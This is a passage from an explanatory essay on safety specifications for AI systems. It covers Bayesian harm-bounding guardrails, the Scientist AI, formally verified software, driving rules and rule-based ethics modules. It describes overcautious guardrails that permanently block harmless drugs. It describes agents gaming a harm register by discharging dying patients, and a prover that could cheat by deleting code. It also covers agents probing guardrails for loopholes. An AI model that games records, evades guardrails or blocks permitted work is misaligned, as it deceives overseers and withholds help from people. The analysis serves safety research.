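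The hospital also doesn't know the true theory's prior weight, 0.2 here, because it doesn't know which theory is true. It has to assume a lower limit for that weight, and if the limit is too high, it will choose an α that is too large.

No α is small enough if the true theory has a prior weight of zero. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this case with a fair coin and only two theories, one that the coin favours heads and one that it favours tails by the same amount. The evidence for one over the other follows a random walk as the tosses come in, so the posterior swings infinitely often between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other. With independent data, the posterior does concentrate on the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy. But those theories can still be wrong about harm, so this doesn't establish a bound on the real risk.

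### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown payoffs. Each of the ten arms had ten yes-or-no features that the agent could see. When the agent chose an arm, its reward was the number of that arm's features that appeared on a hidden list, plus random noise that averaged zero. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists was a theory, and the agent started with equal weight on each.

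The bandit exploded, ending the episode, whenever a reward exceeded a threshold set at roughly the average reward of a typical best arm. The most rewarding arms were therefore the most dangerous. This setup was meant to imitate a business whose profits conflict with safety. An episode lasted at most 25 steps, and the agent favoured arms that it expected to give high rewards.

At each step a guardrail blocked every arm whose estimated probability of explosion exceeded a cap C. If it blocked all ten, the episode ended. The four guardrails differed only in the estimate:

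| Guardrail | Estimated probability of harm |
|---|---|
| Cheating | the probability under the true theory |
| Posterior predictive | the average over all theories |
| Proposition 3.3 | the probability under the theory with the largest posterior × harm |
| Proposition 4.5 | the highest probability among the theories kept at α |

Over 10,000 episodes, the cheating guardrail had almost no deaths when the cap C was small enough. At C = 0.1 it had many, even though its estimates were perfect, because the cap applied to each step separately and the risk built up over the episode. The posterior predictive guardrail had no deaths at small caps, but at larger ones it had frequent deaths and generally earned less reward than the cheating guardrail.

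The results for Proposition 4.5 depended heavily on α. With α near 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and deaths were frequent. The extra risk increased reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 the agent started dying too early to collect it. With α near 0, the guardrail blocked almost every arm, so there were few deaths and little reward, even at the larger caps. With intermediate values of α, it did about as well as simple averaging, sometimes with less reward and more deaths and sometimes with more reward and fewer deaths. The Proposition 3.3 guardrail was about as cautious as Proposition 4.5 with a low α, although the data violated both of its assumptions.

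Each theory starts with a weight of 1/1,024, so the theorem gives no guarantee for any α above about 0.001, and 95% confidence requires an α below about 0.00005. The guarantee therefore applies only when α is so small that the agent is very cautious and earns very little reward.

In a separate test, Bengio and colleagues had the agent choose arms at random, with no guardrail and no explosions, to see how often the Proposition 4.5 estimate was at least as high as the true risk. At larger values of α, this happened far more often than the theorem requires, but only because of the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true risk of 0.5, the estimate was usually too low when α was large. A guardrail can therefore be accurate on average and still fail on the actions that are most important to block.

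Bengio's summary, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, describes these as "toy settings where the Bayesian calculations can be made exactly". A computer can go through all 1,024 theories, the true theory is always among them, and its prior weight is known. Harm is defined as a reward above a fixed threshold, the agent always observes the reward correctly, and nothing in its training rewards it for getting around the guardrail. So the experiment shows that the choice of α trades deaths against reward, but it can't show how severe that tradeoff would be with realistic theories of medicine or software.

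### When the record of harm is wrong

Outside toy examples, data about harm come from a recording process that can fail or that an agent can interfere with. Suppose the hospital's system learns from a register of deaths that omits patients who die at home. The system could then reduce the number of recorded deaths by discharging dying patients.

The two theories that now matter are *Occurred*, under which H = 1 when a patient dies, and *Recorded*, under which H = 1 when the register shows a death. While the register is accurate, both give the same probability to every entry, so the ratio of their posterior weights stays equal to the ratio of their priors, however many entries are observed. The theories disagree only about actions that would make the register wrong. For example, *Occurred* might give a 0.9 probability of harm for discharging a dying patient, while *Recorded* would give 0 because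 the register would not show the death.

Bengio and colleagues offer a partial answer. If α is small enough, then with high probability both theories remain in the set for as long as the register works. The guardrail takes the higher of the two figures, 0.9, and blocks the discharge. If the true theory also counts tampering with the register as harm in itself, the guardrail can block a first act of tampering at any time. Averaging would be weaker here, because equal weights on the two theories would give 0.45, and a prior that favoured *Recorded* would give even less.

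The protection lasts only until the first false record, whether the agent or a clerk caused it. Suppose a patient dies at home and the register lists the patient as alive. If *Occurred* gave that entry a probability of 0.01 and *Recorded* gave it 0.99, the entry multiplies the odds in favour of *Recorded* by 99. From then on the data no longer come from *Occurred*, the theory with the right meaning of harm, so Proposition 4.2 no longer protects its weight. A few more such entries could remove *Occurred* from the set.

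### Harmless actions that stay blocked

The same inability to tell theories apart also causes overcaution. The two treatments described by Richens and colleagues look identical in survival records, but Treatment 1 kills nobody, while Treatment 2 kills a fifth of patients. Suppose a hospital's drug is Treatment 1, and the guardrail starts with equal weight on the theories that it is Treatment 1 and that it is Treatment 2. Survival records will never change those weights. Harm here means being killed by the treatment, so the bound stays at 0.2 however many patients survive, and any cap below 0.2 blocks the drug permanently.

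The first open problem Bengio and colleagues list is that some simple theories fit any amount of data and still class harmless actions as harmful. They suggest using a mentor to demonstrate harmless behaviour, an idea from Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Cohen and Hutter's agent takes the most probable world models until they cover a fixed share β of the posterior, then chooses the policy whose worst result across those models is best. At each step it also samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor from its posterior. If these samples suggest that the mentor would do sufficiently better than the agent's worst case, the mentor acts instead.

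"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" proves that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. It also proves that for any event in a chosen class, a high enough β, the parameter that sets how pessimistic the agent is, makes it very likely that the agent never causes that event for the first time. Nobody has to list the events in advance, which is useful because a complete list of harms is hard to write. However, the agent is generally impossible to compute.

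Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reach a similar result without a Bayesian posterior. They begin with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one untried action leads to permanently high reward and another to permanently low reward. An agent can't tell which is which without trying one, unless it has a mentor to watch. Their agent asks for help in situations unlike those it has seen, and relies on the assumption that what it learns in one state carries over to similar states. Its average shortfall from the mentor's reward and its rate of asking both go to zero over time, even though some mistakes are irreversible.

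The guarantee takes effect slowly when situations differ in many ways. If n numbers describe a state, the bound on the total shortfall after T steps grows like T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants, the bound on the average shortfall per step after a million steps is about 0.03 for n = 1 and about 0.53 for n = 10.

Relying on a mentor also takes continuing human effort. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes a related agent that imitates a trusted person and asks for help when unsure, and concedes that the possible need for ongoing human oversight "may be a significant drawback". The agent follows the principle "Don't do anything I might never do", which explains why such systems ask for help so often.

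### Estimating the posterior

Computing exact posteriors is intractable for any realistic set of theories. Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate them, so that the heavy computation happens before the system runs. They warn that finding the set of theories to keep is much harder than estimating the posterior, because the guardrail needs unlikely theories as well as likely ones.

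Later work has made some progress on the easier half. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) represents the posterior as a small collection of hypotheses that a language model writes in plain English, each weighted by how well it predicts the data. The method can draw hypotheses from the prior but can't compute the prior weight of any one of them, and Proposition 4.5 requires a lower bound on that weight. A small collection may also contain no hypothesis like *Deadly*, in which case nothing would trigger the guardrail.

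Reading probabilities directly from a language model's outputs takes less computation, but the probabilities can be badly wrong. In an example from *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026), the correct posterior given the evidence was 94% on state A and 6% on state B. GPT-4.1-mini put almost all of its raw probability on B, because two phrases in the prompt, taken literally, pointed to B. Correcting the outputs against known answers helps a good deal. In two controlled experiments, *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) recovered exact posteriors with a mean error of about 0.04, where 0 is a perfect match. But a low mean error is weak evidence of accuracy on theories with weights of 1% or less, and those theories can determine the bound.

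Another approach is to drop the weights and check each action against a short list of theories. *CIVeX* (2026) does this for language agents that carry out technical jobs such as restarting a service or migrating data. Its theories are causal graphs, which are diagrams of what affects what. The agent may act only if the action looks beneficial under every graph, even at the low end of the margin of error. If the true graph is on the list, the probability that the agent acts and does harm stays below a chosen limit.

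That limit applies to the probability that the agent acts and does harm, not to the probability of harm given that it has acted. *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?* (2026) draws the same distinction for a similar rule. If a check blocks 99 proposals out of 100 and the one it allows is harmful, the joint rate is 1%, but the rate of harm among actions taken is 100%. The more cautious the check, the less we can infer from such a limit about the actions it allows.

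### The Scientist AI as a guardrail

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) has the most ambitious plan for using these estimates. It proposes a "Scientist AI", a system that explains data and answers questions but has no goals of its own. One of the system's jobs would be to check another AI's proposed actions. It would generate plausible interpretations of the safety specification, estimate the probability that an action violates at least one of them, and reject the action if that probability is above a threshold. For a software patch, an example from *AI Safety* (2026), it might estimate the chances that the patch fixes the fault, interrupts an essential service or opens a new security hole.

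With the interpretation step, nobody has to define "harm" exactly in advance. The step also adds another source of overcaution, because considering more readings of the specification can raise but not lower the probability that the action violates at least one of them.

The system would also treat "someone wrote X" and "X is true" as separate statements, with the truth of X as one possible cause of the writing. An entry in the hospital's register would therefore count as something a clerk wrote, which might be explained by a death or by something else. The guardrail would refuse questions with contradictory or extremely improbable premises, because the probability of harm given an impossible event is undefined and an agent might exploit that. Bengio and colleagues would adapt existing language models in the short term and later train a replacement from scratch, to avoid the human-like goals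 that a model may pick up by imitating people. They say more research is needed on whether such a guardrail could guarantee safety, especially against an agent that hides its aims.

Their prior favours short theories, and ten extra bits of description cut a theory's weight by a factor of 1,024. They use this to argue that theories with hidden agendas will have little weight. The same prior means that Proposition 4.5 requires a very small α. If the true theory takes twenty bits to describe, its weight is about one in a million, and 95% confidence needs an α below about one in twenty million. A realistic theory of how a drug affects patients would take far more than twenty bits.

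In July 2026, LawZero (2026), the nonprofit organisation developing the Scientist AI, announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the system's core components. That month, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presented a safety argument for the part that makes the predictions, together with a guardrail that compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it. The paper's theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that systematically understates harm. Among predictors that fit the training objective about equally well, let R be the largest fraction that are dangerous at the start of training, and let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. The probability is then at most C × R. If R were one in a billion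 and C were a thousand, it would be at most one in a million.

The proof is short once C and R are given, so the strength of the guarantee depends on whether they are small. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is modest because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. Both claims rest on argument rather than measurement, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) mentions experiments that could test them.

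Bengio, Richardson and colleagues suggest a safety margin for ordinary estimation errors. If the estimate is within 0.03 of the exact posterior probability and the cap is 0.1, the guardrail should allow only estimates below 0.07. But the 0.03 error bound holds for most questions the system is likely to meet, and the system may be badly overconfident on rare ones. An agent that searches for loopholes would look for those rare questions, and they leave adversarial questions to future work.

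Their theorem also measures safety against the posterior, whereas Proposition 4.5 bounds the risk under the true theory. A perfectly honest predictor would give 0.062 for the hospital's new dose, even if *Deadly* were true.

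## Forbidding kinds of action instead of outcomes

Every bound on the probability of harm depends on theories about an action's consequences. A rule that forbids a kind of action avoids much of this prediction. A verifier doesn't need a theory of how a drug affects patients to check that a hospital's dosing system never prescribes more than 50 milligrams. Choosing that limit does require such a theory, but doctors can debate the limit before the system runs.

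### Properties of programs and devices

A verifier can prove by induction that nobody can log into a machine without the right credentials. The verifier shows that no session is open when the machine starts, and that no step of the program can open one unless a credential check has just succeeded. This covers every sequence of steps, however long, so no risk builds up over time. The proof doesn't rule out a login by a thief with a stolen password, because the rule only requires that the credentials be correct.

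A similar proof works for a DNA synthesizer that must not make listed pathogens. The verifier shows that the software always compares a sequence with the list before printing it, and that a match stops the job. Biologists still have to decide what goes on the list.

Until recently, proofs like these took too much expert labour for most software. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, took about twenty person-years to verify. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the formal-methods company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

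*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which starts from the libraries' existing fuzz harnesses, small test programs that feed a library random inputs to see whether it crashes. The pipeline compiled each harness and its library into one program and turned the test into a theorem that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the program ends normally, with no memory error or failed assertion. Claude wrote a proof, and a separate program, the Rocq proof checker, checked it. A typical proof ran to about 600,000 lines, and the total was 180 million (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*). Nobody has to read the proofs, because the checker rejects any invalid step, but people still have to trust the checker, the mathematical model of the processor and operating system, and the wording of the theorem.

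None of the 239 theorems needs a baseline, because a crash violates the property whatever another version of the program would have done. But a program that exits immediately also satisfies the property. When Claude found a real bug, it could patch the library and prove the theorem for the patched version, so it could have cheated by deleting code that was hard to prove safe. The pipeline therefore penalised patches, logged them for auditing, and gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected. That proof requires comparing the new program with the old one, so keeping the software useful involved a comparison even though the safety property was absolute.

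### A safe distance between cars

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call an action "absolutely safe" if no accident can follow it at any future time. A car surrounded by traffic has no such action, because a neighbouring car can always swerve into it. A specification could instead cap the probability of an accident, but this is hard to check by driving. To show that a car has a fatal accident less than once in a billion hours, its makers would have to drive it about 30 billion miles, and start again after any change to its planning software.

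Their alternative, *responsibility-sensitive safety*, turns the legal duty of care into rules for driving. The car must never cause an accident, and must be careful enough to make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) lists five rules:

- do not hit anyone from behind
- do not cut in recklessly
- give right of way and never force it
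- take care where visibility is limited
- avoid any collision that you can avoid without causing another

The rule against hitting anyone from behind becomes a minimum distance, which *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives in full:

d_min = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + ρa)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's reaction time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, at b_max. The rear car accelerates at rate a for its whole reaction time and then brakes at b_min, the gentlest braking the rule allows. The first three terms are the distance the rear car covers before stopping, and the last is the distance the front car covers.

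Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10 + 0.25 metres while reacting and reaches 21 m/s, then covers another 21²/8 = 55.1 metres while braking. The front car covers 20²/16 = 25 metres. The minimum distance is therefore about 40.4 metres. With a gap of only 30 metres, the rear car would hit the front one at about 9 m/s in the worst case.

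The answer is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Reaction time | Rear car's gentlest braking | Front car's hardest braking | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m |
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 56.5 m |
| 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 12.8 m |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 15.4 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the parameter values to discussion with regulators. The same proof shows that a car keeps its distance whether the required distance is 15 metres or 40, so most of the rule's ethical content is in the parameters.

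When the car is too close to another both lengthwise and sideways, it must make a "proper response". It brakes if the lengthwise gap was the last to become unsafe, and otherwise stops its sideways movement (*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, 2026). *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) contains formal safety theorems for two cars in one lane, driving in the same direction or towards each other.

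The theorems assume that the car correctly detects where the other vehicles are. If its sensors miss the car in front, it can break the first rule even though its planner follows the formula. The formula is also deliberately cautious. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous scenarios for testing self-driving cars, replaces it with a version closer to the physical limits, because the original classifies as unsafe many situations that a car could still get out of.

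The rules also place responsibility for a collision on the car that departed from the proper response. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that a car may depart from that response in a way that benefits other road users and still be held responsible. Any rule that ignores consequences has this weakness, because it forbids helpful actions along with harmful ones unless someone writes in exceptions.

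### When rules conflict

A car that meets an obstacle too late to stop can hit it or cross a double white line. If the rules forbid both, the car has to break one of them. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the solution that the company nuTonomy used on its self-driving cars.

In a rulebook, each rule is a function that scores a possible course of events by how badly the car breaks the rule. The score is zero for full compliance and higher for worse violations. For example, the score for a speed limit might be the time spent above 45 km/h, so a car forced to break the limit would still get a lower score by slowing down sooner.

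The rules are ranked, though the ranking may be incomplete. Course of events x is at least as good as y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly, there is a higher-ranked rule that y breaks more badly. If "do not collide" ranks above "do not cross the line", the car crosses the line to avoid a collision. If neither "stay in lane" nor "keep clear of parked vehicles" ranks above the other, the planner may pass a parked van by staying in lane or by moving out to keep clear. A rulebook ranks courses of events instead of dividing them into allowed and forbidden, so it always leaves the car at least one option. Censi and colleagues want the car to be able to pick the least catastrophic option when all of them are bad.

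In one of their experiments, ranking collisions by fault changed which lane the planner chose. They gave the planner input in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s². It needed about 13 metres to stop, so a collision would have been unavoidable even if the vehicles had been standing still. With a single rule that scored any collision by its speed, the planner swerved into the oncoming lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way.

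The second rulebook therefore chose the faster collision. Censi and colleagues say that this rulebook fully captures the idea of responsibility-sensitive safety. A court or an insurer may want that, but the people in the vehicles might prefer the slower crash.

Under a strict ranking, a large gain on a lower rule also can never make up for a small loss on a higher one. A car that ranks lower collision speed above passenger comfort would accept any amount of discomfort to make a crash slightly slower. Rules of equal rank can be combined in a weighted sum, which allows trade-offs, but someone has to choose the weights.

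Rulebooks show that absolute predicates on actions and on outcomes are easy to combine in practice. They score whole courses of events, including what other road users do, and one suggested rule measures the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. The list of rules also grows quickly. nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules within a limited area, and Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, down to "do not scare farm animals", would take about 200. They put human safety at the top but thought the order of the other groups of rules was open to debate, and that the public should settle the priorities that concern safety and liability.

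### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

Two hundred rules might cover driving. For an AI system capable enough to threaten humanity's survival, David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, had earlier proposed that a list of prohibitions could still be enough. Dalrymple's *deontic sufficiency hypothesis* ("deontic" means concerned with duties and prohibitions) is a claim about a world model of the kind a verifier uses. It holds that there is a set of features with these properties:

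- People can understand the features, and each gives any finite course of events in the model a number no greater than zero.
- We can be reasonably confident that if all the numbers are near zero, existential safety is highly probable.
- With technology that science can reach, it is feasible, with high probability, to bring all the numbers to zero.

The second and third conditions are each easy to satisfy alone. A requirement that nobody ever die would ensure survival, but no technology can achieve it. An empty list is feasible but protects nobody. The hypothesis is that some list between these extremes meets both conditions, and that finding it is much easier than writing down everything people value. Dalrymple compares this to protecting hearing, since a person who knows nothing about music can still protect an audience's ears by keeping the sound below 80 decibels.

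Dalrymple hopes to fill the list mostly with rules against crossing people's *boundaries*. The mathematical idea is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates a system's inside from its outside. Given the state of the blanket, the two sides are statistically independent:

P(inside, outside | blanket) = P(inside | blanket) · P(outside | blanket).

For a person, the Markov blanket would be roughly the skin and the senses. A bullet breaks through it, but a neighbour's curtains do not, even if the person dislikes them. The definition is appealing because it uses only the structure of the world model, so nobody has to list all the ways to injure a person.

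Statistical independence is not enough to rule out harm, however. Poison in drinking water enters the body by the same route as the water, and a manipulative message enters through the eyes like any other text. In both cases, the person can be harmed while the blanket still satisfies the equation. The specification must also define which changes to the blanket count as violations, including an exception for surgery with consent, and that definition brings back some of the difficulty of defining harm.

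Some deaths involve no boundary crossing. Dalrymple accepts that the rules would probably not protect people from cancer, which develops inside the boundary, and aims instead to prevent violence and pandemics. Starvation also involves no crossing. Dalrymple has described a "night-watchman" AI that would guarantee everyone's basic security, and its objective includes access to natural resources as well as intact boundaries. Each citizen gets a score of zero or less, and the system's score is the lowest of these. If one person's score is −5, the system's score can't be above −5, however well everyone else does.

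The night-watchman has to achieve an outcome as well as follow a rule about its own actions. "Do not cross anyone's boundary" limits only what one system does, while "Keep everyone's boundaries intact" is an outcome requirement that might force a system to use force against an attacker. Existential safety seems to need something like this outcome requirement, since a system that perfectly follows the action rule does nothing to stop a system built elsewhere that breaks it. But a system powerful enough to protect everyone would be very dangerous if it failed.

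The main objection to this approach is that no finite list of rules can ensure existential safety. People writing the rules can forbid only the routes to disaster they have thought of. A system that plans better than they do may find another, and it has a reason to look for one if it is pursuing some goal.

One reply is that a finite list can cover infinitely many cases. The 80-decibel limit applies to music that nobody has written, and a boundary rule, if it worked, would apply to weapons that nobody has invented. A second reply is that the list can be conservative and forbid some harmless acts too. In Dalrymple's proposal, the system would also stay in a box and produce only plans for bounded tasks over a finite period, which limits what the rules have to withstand. Dalrymple is more optimistic about rules that have to hold for a few weeks than for decades.

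These replies show that the objection isn't a proof, but they don't supply a list of suitable features. The hypothesis is that such features exist, so the failure of any one list can't refute it, and only a list that people have good reason to trust would support it. Boundaries are the leading candidate, but the poison example suggests that their definition is unfinished. The hypothesis is more plausible for a system that designs a water filter and then shuts down than for one that runs a country's infrastructure.

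### GRACE: rules that change with experience

Another response to the problem of incomplete lists is to make them easy to correct. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues argue in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) that ordinary AI agents combine moral judgment and planning in one opaque policy, so nobody can inspect or correct the moral part separately. Their architecture divides the work among three modules. A Moral Module uses explicit logic to determine which types of action are permissible. A Decision-Making Module, which can contain almost any existing agent, picks the most useful action of a permissible type. A Guard checks the action and can block it.

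The rules in the Moral Module link a fact to a type of action that the fact is a reason for. In their main example, an AI therapist starts with two:

- *Privacy:* if information is sensitive, protect it.
- *Wishes:* if the patient expresses a wish, follow it. This outranks privacy.

A patient then writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is sensitive, so the module instructs the agent to protect it, and the agent does nothing. A human overseer, the Moral Advisor, reports that doing nothing was wrong because the harm was foreseeable. The module adds a third rule, to report foreseeable harm, and ranks it above privacy.

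Next time, the patient also asks for no intervention. The rule about wishes now conflicts with the rule about reporting, and neither outranks the other. The Moral Module therefore passes on both options as permissible, and the Decision-Making Module selects one, perhaps by estimating how great the danger is. If it selects phoning for help, the Guard can check that the number belongs to an emergency service.

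The example shows where a mistake happened and how to fix it, which is hard to do with a neural network. It also shows two weaknesses. First, the missing rule was discovered only after the agent had failed to act, which is too late if the first failure is a catastrophe. Second, the planner made the hardest decision, although the architecture was supposed to constrain it. An advisor could rank reporting above wishes, but another case would expose another gap. Jahn and colleagues themselves consider an exhaustive list of rules infeasible for therapy. They point to two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, and are still building the full system they plan to evaluate.

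### Permitted acts that add up

Even a complete list of forbidden actions can fail if each action is checked on its own. Lim and colleagues give an example from the kind of software library that Claude verified, which lets a program open a stream of data, read it in pieces and close it. Suppose a program asks for 40 bytes of a 64-byte stream and gets them, then asks for another 40, although only 24 are left. The library should cut the second request down to 24, but it mistakenly compares the request with the full 64 and copies all 40, so it reads 16 bytes of memory that don't belong to the stream.

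Both calls are legal, and the first was harmless. The fuzz harness opens the stream, reads once and closes it. A verifier can therefore prove that the harness never crashes, even though the library still has the bug.

Lim and colleagues propose proving properties of every legal sequence of calls to a library. They write a "verification harness" that turns its input into an arbitrary series of calls, excluding only those that break the library's terms of use, such as reading before opening. A proof then covers every program that uses the library within those terms. They have published harnesses for 29 libraries as open challenges, because the prover must account for sequences of any length and the state the library keeps between calls.

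Like Goodall and Belardinelli's construction, this works for rules whose every breach shows up after finitely many steps, but not for open-ended duties. For example, a rule that a therapist must *eventually* report a danger needs a deadline, because without one there is never a moment at which the therapist has definitely broken it.

Keeping a record of past actions is harder outside a single program. A customer might order a forbidden DNA sequence in pieces, none of which is on the list. A synthesizer that stores past orders could detect this, but not if the customer uses several machines, so the machines would need a shared record. GRACE can express rules about a series of acts, because its action types are conditions on the whole series and its effects. However, its Guard still has to check each act before the later ones have happened.

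Each of these repairs makes the rule depend on more facts about the world. A rule that forbids every series of orders that could together yield a pathogen is close to an outcome prohibition, and a verifier needs a model of the customers to check it. Action rules need little prediction, and this advantage is greatest when one act by one machine can do the damage.

### Does every act cause harm?

Adding up consequences creates the opposite problem for a rule such as "never cause a death". Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill call it the paralysis argument. Many people believe the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons to provide an equal benefit. But a drive to the shops slightly delays other drivers, which changes when people meet and which children they conceive. Over the centuries, those changes will lead to many deaths that would not otherwise have happened and prevent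 about as many, so this belief implies a strong reason not to drive.

Suppose the drive causes 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000, and that causing a death counts twice as much as preventing one. The total is −2,000 + 1,000 = −1,000. A person who stays still does none of this harm and only fails to prevent some, so it seems that people should do as little as possible for their whole lives. An absolute rule has an even worse result because it gives the prevented deaths no weight, and an AI system that obeyed it could hardly take even a simple action such as sending an email.

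The argument doesn't apply to rules that don't mention causing anything. For example, whether a synthesizer has printed a listed sequence doesn't depend on what happens in the next century. But the argument does apply to a boundary rule that covers remote effects, because the consequences of the drive include a crash that breaks someone's bones.

Mogensen and MacAskill's preferred solution is to accept very demanding duties to improve the long-term future. If an act improves that future enough, the benefit can outweigh the harm the act causes. This may be right for people, but it would defeat the purpose of a safety specification. A system could justify killing someone today by citing its own estimate of the benefits in a thousand years, which is the kind of reasoning a prohibition is meant to block.

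A more common approach is to limit which effects count. One could exclude harm that comes about through other people's free choices, which would rule out most of the remote deaths. But that would also excuse a system that sells a weapon to someone it knows is a murderer. One could instead count only foreseeable harm, but the driver can foresee that somebody will die, even without knowing who.

Responsibility-sensitive safety sets fixed duties for a car instead. A car that keeps its distance and responds properly has met them, whatever its presence on the road leads to later. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose this approach because they wanted to prove that a car follows the rules. They warn that many interpretations of the duty of care are impossible to check because of "butterfly effects", in which a seemingly innocent action leads much later to an accident that is the car's fault. Fixed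 duties work well for driving, where centuries of accidents have shown which duties matter. For a new kind of AI system, nobody knows yet which slow or indirect harms the list of duties would leave out.

The remaining answer is to consider each person separately, as Aboodi, Borer and Enoch do with the skiers. For any particular person, the drive is about as likely to prevent an early death as to cause one, so nobody has a complaint against it. A rule could forbid only acts that raise some person's risk of death by more than a small threshold. This would permit the drive but still forbid poisoning the water supply. But raising a risk means making it higher than it would otherwise have been, so the rule is now a comparative predicate, and someone has to choose its baseline.

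## Where absolute specifications still need a baseline

A rule against raising someone's risk is openly comparative. Other specifications look absolute but contain a comparison that is easier to miss. Three questions will find most of these:

1. Does harm that would have happened anyway count against the system?
2. What does the system do when the specification rejects every action, and why is that safe?
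3. Does the definition of "harm" itself compare one state of affairs with another?

### Harm that would happen anyway

Suppose the designers of a question-answering system define harm as "a pandemic begins within the year" and cap its probability at 1%. If the yearly chance of a pandemic is 2% whatever the system does, the cap blocks every answer, even one that only gives the boiling point of water. A cap of 3% would let the system answer, but it would also allow an answer that adds almost a percentage point to the risk.

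One fix is to count only harm that investigators can physically trace to the system, as in "no outbreak begins with a sequence from this machine". They can check this by matching sequences, and the result does not depend on whether the customer could have bought the sequence elsewhere.

Advice rarely leaves a trace in the harm it contributes to. If someone reads ten sources and then builds a weapon, nothing about the weapon shows which source mattered. In such cases, writers tend to use a word such as "cause", as in RobotCorp's limit on the probability that its agent causes unacceptable harm. But the usual test of causation compares what happened with what would have happened without the agent, which requires a default action.

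The other repair is to measure the background risk and compare against it openly.

### A guardrail that compares an answer with silence

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues do this in the guardrail for their AI predictor. The designers choose a harmful event H. Before releasing an answer q, the guardrail estimates the probability of H if the system releases q and the probability if it withholds q. It then computes

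Δ = max(0, logit P(H | c, release q) − logit P(H | c, withhold q)),

where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The context c includes the question and sometimes the history of earlier ones. If Δ is at least α, a limit that the designers set, the system returns a "no prediction" symbol instead of the answer.

In the pandemic example, the probability is 2% whether or not the system gives the boiling point of water, so Δ is 0 and the system can answer. The guardrail counts only the harm that an answer adds, mainly so that nobody has to assume anything about the level of background risk. If the system cannot influence H, every answer scores zero.

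Designers still have to define H. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call this a very difficult normative question, and add that a definition able to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

They also caution that the comparison assumes withholding is the conservative option, because nothing happens when the system stays silent. They say the limit needs a separate analysis where silence carries risk, and that a system that acts in the world needs a conservative default action or policy.

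For example, suppose a caller asks how to treat someone who has swallowed a toxin. The victim has a 0.6 chance of dying without an answer, 0.55 with a mediocre answer, and 0.1 with the best answer. A guardrail working as designed would pass the mediocre answer because it is slightly better than no answer. It would also block an answer that raised the risk to 0.7, which would score about 0.44 against a limit of 0.3, but the victim would still face the 0.6 risk.

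### What a limit on log-odds allows

The guardrail measures excess risk on a logarithmic scale. In the disease case from Richens and colleagues, the probability of death is 0.5 without treatment and 0.2 under either treatment. The odds of death fall from 1 to 1/4, so the log-odds change by ln(1/4), or about −1.39. The guardrail counts any decrease as zero excess risk, so both treatments pass. Like a cap on deaths, it can't distinguish a treatment that kills a fifth of its patients from one that kills none.

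The scale can score a small increase in risk higher than a much larger one. A rise from 1 in a million to 10 in a million scores about 2.30, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 scores ln 9, or about 2.20. A limit of 2.25 would therefore block the first and allow the second, although the second adds more than 40,000 times as much probability.

The limit is really a limit on how much an answer may multiply the odds:

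| Limit α | Odds multiplied by | From 1 in a million to | From 1% to | From 50% to |
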